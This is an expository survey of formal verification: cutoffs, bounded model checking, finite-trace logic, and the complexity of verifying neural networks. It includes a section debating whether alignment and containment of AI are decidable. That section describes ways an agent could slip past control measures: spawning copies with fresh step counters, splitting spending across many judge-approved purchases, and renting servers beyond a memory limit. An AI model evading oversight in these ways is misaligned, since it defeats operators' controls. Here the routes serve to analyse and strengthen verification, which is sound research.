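Claims about all runs of a sub-model can also transfer to the full system if the missing part counts as a failure. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines "negative sub-models", which keep some states and replace every step into a removed state with a step into one extra state, where every listed fact is false. If "safe" is one of those facts and every run of the sub-model is safe at every step, no run reaches the extra state. No run of the full system can therefore leave the kept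 states, so the full system is always safe too.

Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a finite system satisfies exactly the same properties as the infinite one under two further conditions. The database must never contain more than b values at once, although new values may replace old ones forever. The agents must also treat values they don't refer to by name as interchangeable, so that order number 17 could just as well be number 94. The finite system needs 2b values (for the states before and after a step), plus one for each named value, plus the number of variables in the property or the number of parameters in the agents' actions, whichever is larger. With b = 20, five named values, three variables and four parameters, 49 values are enough. Checking the finite system can still take an exponential amount of memory.

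Bounding the data doesn't always make verification faster. In *VERIFAS*, Li, Deutsch and Vianu (2017) present a verifier for business processes with unbounded data. It ran more than ten times faster than their earlier verifier, which used a standard model checker and could not handle unbounded sets of records. They credit the speedup to a compact representation of states and several optimisations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bounding the data.

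### A finite structure that proves safety for every size

A small structure can also prove that a fault is impossible at any size. In Lisitsa's method, an engineer writes axioms that prove a state is reachable whenever the system can reach it. If the system could reach a bad state, the axioms would prove the sentence "some bad state is reachable". The engineer then looks for a structure in which all the axioms are true and that sentence is false. As with the supervision rules, one such structure is enough, because it shows that the axioms don't prove the sentence and therefore that the system can't reach a bad state.

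A small example in Lisitsa's *First-order finite satisfiability vs tree automata in safety verification* (2011) amounts to a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at every step. The task is to show that it never reaches 1. Slightly simplified, the axioms are "0 is reachable" and "if x is reachable, so is x + 1 + 1". Take a structure with two objects, Even and Odd, in which adding 1 leads from Even to Odd and from Odd to Even. Let 0 be Even, and let only Even be reachable. Both axioms are true, the second because adding 1 twice leads from Even back to Even. But "1 is reachable" is false, since 1 is Odd, so the axioms do not imply it. A structure with two objects is therefore enough to prove that the counter never reaches 1, even though the counter has infinitely many reachable values.

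This structure divides all the numbers into two groups, with no step leading from the group containing 0 to the group containing 1. It therefore describes an inductive invariant of the kind that verifiers of distributed protocols look for, rather than a smaller version of the counter.

The same method works for agents. In one protocol, any number of agents stand in a line, and each is green, black, blue or red. They all start green, and a red agent is using a resource that only one may use at a time. A green agent may turn black if all the others are green or black, a black one may turn blue, and a blue one may turn red if every agent to its left is green. A red agent goes back to black, and a black one may return to green. Mace4, a program that searches for finite structures, took 0.03 seconds to find one that proves two agents are never red at the same time, however long the line is. In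 *Finite countermodels for safety verification of parameterized tree systems* (Lisitsa, 2011), Mace4 took the same time for a protocol that passes a token up and down a tree.

Lisitsa warns that for some safe systems every suitable structure is infinite, so the search never ends. He proves that a finite structure exists for a large class of problems, namely those where a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a line of symbols) can recognise a set of configurations that includes every reachable one and no bad ones.

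### The small-scope hypothesis

Engineers often have neither a cutoff nor an invariant but check all small cases anyway. Daniel Jackson, who developed the modelling language Alloy, justified this with his "small-scope hypothesis" that most faults in a design show up in some small case. Alloy's analyser therefore searches all structures up to a size the user chooses.

Alexandr Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Java programs for data structures. They found that running the programs on every input up to a small size could exercise all of the code and detect most of the faults they had planted. However, a tool had created those faults by making small changes to the code, and programmers' own mistakes may be different. Proven cutoffs also support the hypothesis, but only for the classes of systems they cover.

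Checks on small cases do not always settle larger ones. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported a fault in the standard Java library's binary search that had gone unnoticed for about nine years. To find the middle of a range, the program added two positions and halved the sum. In arrays with about a billion elements or more, the sum could exceed the largest 32-bit integer and become negative. Bloch had followed a textbook program whose author had proved it correct, but the proof treated integers as unlimited.

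The hypothesis can't be a theorem about all systems, since even for a simple template the smallest failing team may have 5,000 agents or five billion. It is a good reason to search small cases for faults, but finding none doesn't guarantee that larger cases are free of them. Fixed limits in the implementation are a sensible place to look for exceptions, because faults like Bloch's appear only when a system exceeds the capacity of one of its counters or buffers.

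### "Always" and "eventually" when a run stops

Requirements in temporal logic describe traces, the sequences of states or actions in a run. The usual version of the logic assumes that traces never end. Another version, finite-trace logic, applies the same operators to traces that stop. A monitor, a program that checks a run as it happens, often has to evaluate a requirement about endless traces from only the steps so far. It can report "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

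| Requirement | On an endless trace | On a trace that stops | Verdicts a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always p | p holds at every step | p holds at every step up to the last | False or inconclusive |
| Eventually p | p holds at some step | p holds at some step up to the last | True or inconclusive |
| Always eventually p | p holds at infinitely many steps | p holds at the last step | Inconclusive only |
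| Eventually always p | From some step on, p holds at every step | p holds at the last step | Inconclusive only |

On endless traces, "always eventually" and "eventually always" are different requirements. A robot that visits its charger at every tenth step forever satisfies "always eventually at the charger", but not "eventually always at the charger", because it leaves after each visit.

On a trace that stops at step N, "always eventually p" and "eventually always p" are both true exactly when p holds at step N. "Always eventually p" means that from every step, p holds then or later. Nothing comes after step N, so p must hold there, and if it does, the condition is also met for every earlier step. "Eventually always p" means that p holds from some step through the end, which includes step N. If p holds at step N, that starting step can be N itself.

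So the robot satisfies both requirements if its shift ends at step 480, during a visit to the charger, but violates both if the shift ends at step 485, even though it charged just as regularly. An engineer who wants regular charging over a finite shift has to write a different requirement, such as "the robot visits the charger at least once in every ten steps".

The choice of logic also matters for the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. Suppose an agent receives a request at step 98 and the run stops at step 100 with no answer. In finite-trace logic this is a violation, because there is no later step in which the answer could come. A monitor for endless runs returns "inconclusive", since the answer might come at step 101 or never. The violation verdict is right if the operator has switched the agent off for good, but premature if the 100 steps are an extract from the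 log of an agent that is still working.

### When a bounded search is a full proof

Bounded model checking looks for faults in runs of up to k steps. It writes the question as a formula in which s₀ to sₖ are the states of a possible run and ∨ means "or":

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

A solver then searches for a sequence of states that makes the formula true. Any such sequence is a run that starts in an allowed initial state, follows the system's rules and reaches a bad state. If the solver proves that there is none, no run reaches a bad state within k steps, and the user can increase k to check longer runs.

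A finite search can also find violations that occur only on endless runs. Suppose the requirement is "eventually the robot reaches its charger", and the solver finds a run of ten states in which the robot is never at the charger and can go from the tenth state back to the fifth. The robot can then repeat the fifth through tenth states forever without reaching the charger, which violates the requirement. In a system with finitely many states, every violated requirement of temporal logic has a counterexample that consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop.

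A search up to step k that finds no violation is a full proof if the requirement has a deadline of at most k steps, or if the operator stops every run by step k. If the requirement is that the system never reaches a bad state, the search is also a full proof when every reachable state is at most k steps from the start. A shorter search can miss a bad state. For example, if an 8-bit timer starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step and causes a fault at 255, a search must cover 255 steps to find the fault. In general, the farthest state in a system with n states can be n − 1 steps from the start.

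The user usually doesn't know how many steps away the farthest reachable state is. A solver can test whether any run lasts k + 1 steps without repeating a state. If none does, every reachable state is within k steps, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. But this test may require checking far more steps than necessary. In a system with 1,000 states, each of which leads directly to all the others, every state is one step away, but a run can visit all 1,000 before repeating one.

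Another method, k-induction, often needs far fewer steps. The solver checks that the first k states of every run are good, and that any k good states in a row can only lead to another good state. If both hold, every state on every run is good. With k = 1, the second condition says that being good is an inductive invariant. A larger k can succeed where k = 1 fails. Suppose some good state X leads to a bad one, but the system can never reach X and no good state leads to it. X makes the proof fail with k = 1 but not with k = 2, because X can't be the second of two good states in a row.

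An agent whose state includes real numbers has infinitely many possible states, and the number of steps needed to reach them may have no upper limit. Hosseini and colleagues say that one common limitation of earlier verification methods for systems with neural networks is that they check only a bounded number of steps. Their own method also covers unbounded properties, including stability, meaning that the agent reaches its target and then stays there for long enough. For agents with real-valued states, a bounded search that finds no fault usually doesn't rule out faults at later steps.

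### What "in the limit" promises a run of fixed length

Many theorems about learning algorithms describe what happens in the limit. In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, converges to the correct values with probability 1. One condition is that the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often. This is an "always eventually" requirement on an endless trace, so no finite run can meet it.

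Convergence means that for every margin, there is a step after which the error stays below that margin. That step can come arbitrarily late. If we replace the first million terms of a sequence of errors that converges to 0 with any other numbers, the sequence still converges to 0. A proof of convergence alone therefore doesn't limit how large the errors can be in a run of a million steps.

The same is true of guarantees that something happens "eventually, with probability 1". Suppose a robot on an endless straight track moves one position left or right at random at each step, and its charger is 100 positions away. The robot will reach the charger with probability 1, but about 68% of such robots have not reached it after 10,000 steps, and about 8% have not reached it after a million.

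A guarantee for a fixed run requires a proof that gives a rate with explicit numbers. If the error after t steps is at most 5/√t, then after 10,000 steps it is at most 0.05. Many theorems bound the error only by an unspecified constant divided by √t. If that constant is 5 million, the bound after 10,000 steps is 50,000.

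## Does limiting an AI system to finite resources make its alignment decidable?

An AI system is aligned if it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. Some researchers argue that no algorithm can decide whether a system is aligned, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Others reply that real computers have finite memory and that engineers can force programs to stop, so a verifier could in principle check every case. Much of the disagreement is about whether the verifier has to handle every possible program, every finite machine, or only the system that somebody wants to deploy.

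### Why no algorithm can check every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural (the technical term is "semantic") if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a password" meets both conditions, and so would most definitions of alignment.

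The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever sends a forbidden command. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then sends the forbidden command. The new program sends the command if and only if T halts on I. The checker could therefore determine whether T halts on I, which no algorithm can do for every T and I.

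Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this construction in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the most gifted humans. A control program that contains this AI would have to let it run only when it will not harm anyone. In their proof, the forbidden command is a procedure that harms people, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm. They also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every Turing machine, and conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem in general.

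Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are predictable, and that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs. They consider such restrictions useless for superintelligence, which would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because programmers can write a calculator program in a Turing-complete language and still prove that it adds correctly. The enormous range of inputs is a more serious difficulty.

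In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a recent proof by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Großmann adds that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

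### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that many traits people want in an AI system are not purely behavioural. Two programs can give the same outputs for the same inputs and still work differently inside. For example, one might write a secret into its memory and erase it before answering. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only that program leaks it. Rice's theorem does not apply to a trait that separates two such programs. Speed can matter in the same way. If a self-driving bus is heading for a cliff, a program that takes too long to choose a course is no use, even if it would eventually have chosen well.

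Fox concludes that it is still open whether containment, morality and intelligence are decidable traits, because that depends on how people define them. The objection doesn't show that they are decidable, since a trait that depends on a program's code as well as its behaviour can still be undecidable. For instance, no algorithm can decide whether a program begins with a comment and halts on every input. If one could, anyone could add a comment to a program and use the algorithm to find out whether it always halts, which is impossible to decide in general. The objection also doesn't affect the harm result of Alfonseca and colleagues, at least for their definition of harm, because they derive it directly from the halting problem without Rice's theorem.

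However, some properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are decidable, such as "always stops within 1,000 steps". A Turing machine can read at most 1,000 symbols of its input in that time, so a verifier only has to run it on inputs up to that length. During the same runs, the verifier can check whether the machine ever sends a forbidden command. This is undecidable for arbitrary programs, but the step limit makes the check finite.

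### The case for finite systems

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem but argue that engineers should build systems to which it doesn't apply. They assume somebody has already written a "judge", a program that reads an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge returns "true" for its output on every input. They recognise that writing the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

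An ordinary feed-forward network passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs (about a million for 20 bits), and a verifier can run the network on each one and apply the judge to the output. Melo and colleagues call the problem "decidable, though intractable" because the number of cases doubles with every extra bit.

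They suggest filtering the network's outputs, which takes less computation than verifying the network. The system releases an output if the judge approves it, and otherwise releases a fallback output that the judge is known to approve. The complete system is then aligned by the judge's standard, whatever the network does, as long as the network and the judge always stop. However, running the judge takes time, and the system gives fewer useful answers. The method also requires an acceptable fallback for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car at high speed may have no command that is safe in every situation.

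A loop around the network can remove the guarantee that the system stops. Each call to a language model stops because the model generates tokens until it produces an end marker or the surrounding software cuts it off at a maximum number. But an agent may keep calling the model until some condition is met, which may never happen. A judge that examines only the agent's final output may then never receive one. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that ends the whole process after a fixed number of steps. This counter has to cover everything the agent starts. If the agent can launch a copy of itself with a fresh counter, the series of copies may continue forever even though each copy stops.

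A judge that checks each output separately can fail even if the loop stops. For example, if it approves any purchase of up to €100, an agent can spend €100,000 through 1,000 approved purchases. To prevent this, the judge has to check the history of the run as well as the latest command.

Melo and colleagues also propose building the limit into the system's goal. The system's utility would be the reward for the state it reaches minus a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system maximises that utility and can avoid further penalty by stopping. A trained network may have learned to pursue something else. A counter in the surrounding software works whatever the network's goals are.

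### Why halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs are bounded too. For any program M, one can write a second program that reads a number n, runs M for n steps, and prints "bad" if M has halted by then and "good" otherwise. The second program stops on every input. But it prints "bad" for some n exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every program built this way, whether it ever prints "bad".

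Their example of a network with L-bit inputs avoids this problem because L is fixed. A step limit also avoids it for an agent that can read only a limited amount of data per step. An agent that takes at most 1,000 steps and reads at most a million bits per step can read at most a billion bits, so the number of possible runs is finite. Input here includes any random numbers used to choose tokens and any notes saved from earlier runs.

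A finite system can still have too many states to check. Melo and colleagues want designers to aim for something like 2⁸⁰ possible states rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that examined a billion billion states per second would get through 2⁸⁰ of them in about two weeks. A memory of only 125 kilobytes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 301,030 digits. Melo and colleagues also concede that a system whose alignment is decidable may still turn out to be misaligned.

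### The case against: all finite configurations

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, replies directly to Melo and colleagues. It grants that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite structure is safe. But it argues that an AGI, which it takes to be a Turing-complete system that can rewrite itself, needs a guarantee over all finite hardware configurations, because nobody knows which one the next self-modification will produce. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can settle all questions of that kind. On this view, restricting an AGI to finite machines makes the safety of each fixed system decidable but leaves the guarantee that the AGI needs undecidable.

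The preprint adds that even one fixed structure can be too hard to check in practice. It concludes that no verifier for AGI can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) at the same time.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving particular claims about all finite structures, such as the claim that every finite organisation breaks one of the three supervision rules. A sound algorithm can confirm the claims it manages to prove and return "unknown" for the rest. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier that certifies such claims cannot be an algorithm, but that holds only if the verifier must confirm every true claim.

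The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to illustrate undecidability, shows that hard cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved. The problem is to find the longest time a Turing machine with n states can run on an initially blank tape before it halts. No algorithm can do this for every n. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021, about forty machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all, with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine with two symbols halts after more than 47,176,870 steps.

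A company that deploys an AI system also doesn't need a verifier that can handle every first-order sentence. It only needs to check one design against a list of properties, and it can choose a design that makes those properties easier to prove. If the verifier returns "unknown", the company can change the design or decide not to deploy it. The company will lose some safe designs this way because the verifier is incomplete, but protecting the public depends on soundness, not completeness.

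No deployment needs a guarantee for hardware of unlimited size, either. A fixed memory limit makes the question decidable, just as a maximum of forty agents did for the supervision rules, but the company then has to make sure the limit holds. An agent that can rent more servers has no fixed limit, so a proof based on one would not cover it.

If a design is unsafe in some finite configuration, a search through ever larger configurations will eventually find the violation. Gumbau Mezquita uses this fact in the proof but not in the discussion of what verifiers can do. Such a search can't certify that a design is safe, but the restriction to finite structures helps someone trying to show that a design is dangerous.

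### Hardness and a single machine

Gumbau Mezquita uses chess to show that a single finite structure can be intractable. Chess has finitely many positions (the preprint gives about 10⁴⁴), yet nobody can examine them all, and chess on N × N boards is PSPACE-complete, at least with a suitable limit on the number of moves. But the PSPACE result describes how the work grows with N, so it doesn't apply to the 8 × 8 board by itself, which is hard to solve because it has so many positions.

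A problem can be hard in general even though a particular finite case of it can be solved. Checkers on N × N boards is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved the ordinary 8 × 8 game by proving that perfect play leads to a draw. The proof took years of computing, but they didn't have to examine every position.

The preprint's formal theorem also concerns a growing family of questions, but in this one the structure stays fixed and the specification varies. A company with one structure and one specification has only one question to answer, which may be very hard, depending on the details of the system.

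The theorem's conclusion about running times is also stronger than its assumption supports. The assumption is that P (the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms) differs from PSPACE, and the conclusion is that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. But the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, for example, is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm but far faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps. For n = 1,000, the first takes about 10³⁰ steps and the second about 10³⁰¹. Neither is practical at that size, but ruling out the first would require a stronger assumption than P ≠ PSPACE.

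In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also assumes, without proof, that alignment specifications need a logic expressive enough to describe every property in PSPACE. Many safety requirements are simpler. To check that a system never reaches a forbidden state, a verifier only has to follow the possible steps from the starting state, which takes polynomial time in the number of states. The obstacle is that the number of states can double with each added bit of memory.

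### Systems that change themselves

The second half of the preprint is about self-modification, and describes an update as a rule that takes the code of one program and returns the code of the next. It then uses Rice's theorem to show that, if the rule meets certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that, even if we know that the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. The theorem does not imply this, and one of the preprint's own examples is a counterexample. There, a program counts as safe if it halts on every input, and the update produces a program that never halts on any input except 0. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct whenever the current version is safe.

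The claim is true for some other update rules. Suppose version 1 prints "ready" and stops, but also contains the code of some program M. The update replaces it with version 2, which runs M and sends a forbidden command if M halts. Version 1 is safe whatever M is, but the system stays safe after the update if and only if M never halts, which no algorithm can determine for every M.

However, this example depends on M having unlimited memory. On a computer with fixed memory and no outside changes, a self-modifying program goes through finitely many states, each of which includes its current code. The whole sequence of versions is therefore the behaviour of one finite machine. The preprint's result about fixed structures implies that exhaustive search can decide whether that machine ever does something forbidden, although the search may be far too long to carry out.

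The output filter is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. A company could retrain the network inside the filter every night, forever, and the filter would still block every output that the judge rejects. The proof requires only that each new network stops within the time limit and that no update can alter the filter, the judge or the limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting updates can take a system outside the theorem, but says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

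The argument about supervision has a similar gap. According to the preprint, only another AGI can supervise an AGI, so each supervisor needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A capable AI system could be required to prove that its next version is safe, and a small fixed program could check the proof line by line. People would have to verify that program once. The preprint discusses this method as "proof-carrying code" and objects that the system could not make safe changes whose proofs are too long. That is a real limitation, but it doesn't require an endless series of supervisors.

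A certificate for one version still does not automatically cover the next. The proof applies to a particular program with particular limits, and the next version may have different weights, a longer context window, a new tool or a higher step limit. Gumbau Mezquita calls the time between the start of a new version and the end of its verification an uncertified window. An operator can avoid this window by keeping the old version running until the check is complete. But if a check takes a week and the operator wants to update every night, it has to delay most of the updates, run unverified versions, or find a proof that also covers the updates.

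## How hard is it to check a neural network once input length and precision are bounded?

A cap on input length or numerical precision can turn an undecidable question about a neural network into a decidable one, but the answer may still take far too long to compute. The amount of computation needed depends on the type of network, what the cap limits, and sometimes how the cap is written in the problem statement.

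The results below all concern whether any input makes a network give a certain output. This question arises in verification, when people look for a counterexample such as a badly formed text that a format checker accepts. Sälzer and colleagues point out that it also arises when people try to explain a network's decisions. For example, the claim that a spam filter rejects every message containing two particular phrases is false if the filter accepts even one message containing both.

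### A transformer that checks a tiling

Sälzer and colleagues study transformer encoders, which take a whole text and return one verdict, such as "spam" or "not spam". An encoder first turns each token and its position into a list of numbers. Its layers then update these lists through attention, which scores every position for relevance and averages the lists according to the scores. The undecidability proof covers an idealised class of encoders in which only the positions with the highest score count (a rule called hardmax). Transformers in practice normally use softmax, which gives every position some weight. The idealised encoders also compute with exact numbers, and the list for position i contains i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.

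The proof uses a tiling puzzle. There are finitely many types of tile, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side and which may lie one below the other. The board is a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. One given tile must come first and another must come last. The problem is to decide whether a triangle of some size can be completed.

Such a puzzle can describe a run of a Turing machine, much like the grid in Trakhtenbrot's proof. Each row of tiles represents the machine at one moment, and the rules match the machine's instructions. A triangle is large enough because the machine starts at the left end of the tape and reaches at most one new cell per step. If the last tile represents halting, a complete triangle exists exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can solve every puzzle of this kind.

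Now write the triangle as a text, row by row, with one token per tile. For any set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder with four layers that accepts a text exactly when it spells out a correct triangle. Take the token at position 7, counting positions, rows and columns from 0:

- **Layers 1 and 2** work out the tile's row and column. Rows start at positions 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, which are the sums 0 + 1 + … + i. Four rows have started by position 7, so the tile is in row 3, and its column is 7 − 6 = 1. Attention does the counting by averaging over four positions, of which only the first carries a 1. The average is 1/4, which reveals that there were four.
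- **Layer 3** compares the tile with its neighbours. The next tile in the row is at position 8, and the one below is at position 7 + 3 + 1 = 11. Small networks inside the layer output 0 if the rules allow the combination and a positive number if they don't.
- **Layer 4** combines these error signals from the whole text, and the encoder accepts only if all of them are 0.

The encoder therefore accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so the question about encoders is undecidable too.

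This argument requires precision with no upper limit, but not exact numbers. The largest numbers in the computation grow only polynomially with the text length n, so a number of bits proportional to log n is enough to avoid harmful rounding. The construction uses about 4 log₂ n bits, or roughly 80 for a text of a million tokens. The question is therefore still undecidable for encoders whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

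The construction depends on hardmax, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether something similar works with softmax. As with other undecidability results, a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible.

### Capping the length of the text

If a text can have at most n tokens, we can decide whether an encoder accepts any text by trying all of them, since there are finitely many. An accepted text is a certificate, and checking it takes time polynomial in n and the encoder's size. This puts the problem in NP if n is written in unary, but only in NEXPTIME if n is written in binary.

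Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when the limit on input length is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when it is written in binary, for any class of networks that includes their idealised encoders. The notation matters because complexity classes measure time against the length of the question, which includes the limit. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 strokes, so a text of 1,000 tokens is about as long as the question. In binary, the same limit takes ten digits, and a text of the maximum length is exponentially longer than the written limit.

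The choice of notation does not change how much work it takes to check a particular encoder up to a particular limit. If an encoder stores a separate list of numbers for each position, its description is longer than its maximum input, so the NP result is more informative for that encoder.

### Capping the precision

Fixed-width arithmetic makes it decidable whether a network accepts at least one text, even if texts can have any length. The clearest case is an encoder whose position codes repeat every p positions, which is common in practice. If such an encoder accepts a text, it also accepts one of limited length, because parts of a long text can be cut out without changing the result.

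We can divide a very long accepted text into blocks of p tokens. Attention adds up contributions from along the text, so after each block we can record all the running totals in the computation. With b bits per number, each total has at most 2ᵇ possible values, so there are finitely many possible records. In a long enough text, two records must be identical, just as two of the n + 1 names in the supervision example had to belong to the same agent.

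The proof then removes the blocks between those two points, while keeping at least one copy of each kind of block in the text so that hardmax still selects the same highest scores. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, because the cut removed a whole number of periods, and the totals continue from the same values. The encoder's output therefore doesn't change. Further cuts shorten the text until its length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the encoder's size, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

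This argument fails when precision grows with log n, because a longer text then allows more possible totals, so no two records have to match.

The length limit is far too large to try every text. For an encoder of size s, the proof allows texts of up to 2^(s⁶) blocks, which is 2^1,000,000 blocks even for a toy encoder of size 10.

Even position codes that aren't designed to repeat can't stay distinct forever in fixed-width arithmetic. An 8-bit position counter, for example, either returns to 0 after 255 or stays at 255. The problem is therefore decidable for encoders with arbitrary position codes too, and Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NEXPTIME-hard for them. They don't prove a matching lower bound for encoders with repeating codes. Their hardness proof requires an encoder that rejects texts longer than a given triangle, and with repeating codes the period would apparently have to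 be as long as the text. The encoder would then be exponentially large, because the period counts towards its size.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network takes a fixed number of input values, so its input length is already bounded. With exact arithmetic, those values can still be chosen in infinitely many ways, but verification is decidable. The standard problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, recall the proof that this problem is NP-complete.

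Most units in these networks apply a function called ReLU. If a unit's input is positive, the unit is active and passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. The certificate is the list of active units. This list fixes how each unit treats its input, so the whole network becomes a linear function. Finding a suitable input is then a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

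The small maximum network from Bollig's notes, max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, has one ReLU unit and therefore two cases. To look for a counterexample to "the output is at least x₁", a verifier solves one linear program for each:

- If the unit is active, x₁ ≥ x₂ and the output is x₁. A counterexample would need x₁ < x₁, which is impossible.
- If the unit is inactive, x₁ ≤ x₂ and the output is x₂. A counterexample would need x₂ < x₁, which contradicts x₁ ≤ x₂.

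Checking two small systems of inequalities is thus enough to decide whether the property holds for all pairs of real numbers. The number of cases doubles with each ReLU unit, though, so a network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ cases. Many of these may be impossible, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

The proof of NP-hardness builds logical formulas out of ReLU units. With 0 for false and 1 for true, "not x" is 1 − x, and "a or b or c" is the sum a + b + c, capped at 1. An extra group of units detects inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning. The network can then produce the required output exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete.

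Quantisation changes the first half of this proof. A quantised network rounds after its operations, so it is not linear even when the active units are known. But each input has a fixed number of bits, so the input itself can be the certificate, and running the network once checks it. The hardness proof still works because its sums are small and its weights are simple numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, which any reasonable format represents exactly. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that verification is NP-complete for quantised networks with linear conditions, as it is for exact networks.

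### Is quantisation responsible for the PSPACE result?

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) had earlier reached a different conclusion. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, they proved that a version of the problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, and inferred that such networks are harder to verify than idealised ones.

Unlike the version above, theirs lets the conditions use bit-vector logic, which works on the individual bits of a number and can express, for instance, that the last bit of the output is 0. The number of bits is also given separately, in binary, so 31 digits are enough to specify arithmetic with more than a billion bits per number.

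The proof needs these enormous numbers. It starts from formulas such as "for every a there is a b such that for every c …", whose truth is PSPACE-complete to decide. If a formula has k "for every" variables, a table of the right choices for b can have up to 2ᵏ entries. A single 2ᵏ-bit input can hold the whole table, and bitwise operations then check all its entries at once. With thirty "for every" variables, each number has over a billion bits.

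In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the richer specification language instead of quantisation. Their own theorems suggest a slightly different account, in which the language and the binary bit width are both necessary:

- With bit-vector conditions, but weights already stored at the network's bit width, the problem is NP-complete. The description of the network is then at least as long as a single number, so an input is a short certificate.
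- With a bit width written in binary, but only linear conditions, they again find NP-completeness. This proof is brief. It takes a limit on the size of solutions from exact linear programming, without explaining why rounding preserves it.
- With both together, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant number of bits. For floating-point numbers in general, it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, and the exact class is unknown.

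A chip with 8 or 16 bits per number has no room for such a table, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on it. Henzinger and colleagues note that their logic can express more than the specifications most often used in practice.

### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks classify objects, such as accounts in a social network, by their features and connections. Each layer updates the numbers attached to an account, using their current values and the sum of the neighbouring accounts' numbers. A graph can have any number of nodes, so even with fixed-width arithmetic there are infinitely many possible inputs.

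Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, consider properties such as "the network identifies every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute as a bot". In their worked example, an account's score is its messages per minute divided by 125. Their method refutes the claim that every account sending at least 100 messages a minute scores at least 0.9. It constructs a counterexample, an account that sends 100 messages a minute and so scores 0.8.

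The problem is in PSPACE because each layer passes information only one step along the graph. In a network with three layers, the verdict on an account depends only on accounts up to three steps away. The full tree of neighbours may be exponentially large, but the algorithm can guess and check the values along one branch, then erase them before starting the next, so it only needs memory for one branch at a time. The hardness proof uses only three bits per number, so reducing precision to that level doesn't make the problem easier. Fixing the number of layers and setting a small limit on the neighbours of each node does, and brings the search for a counterexample down to NP.

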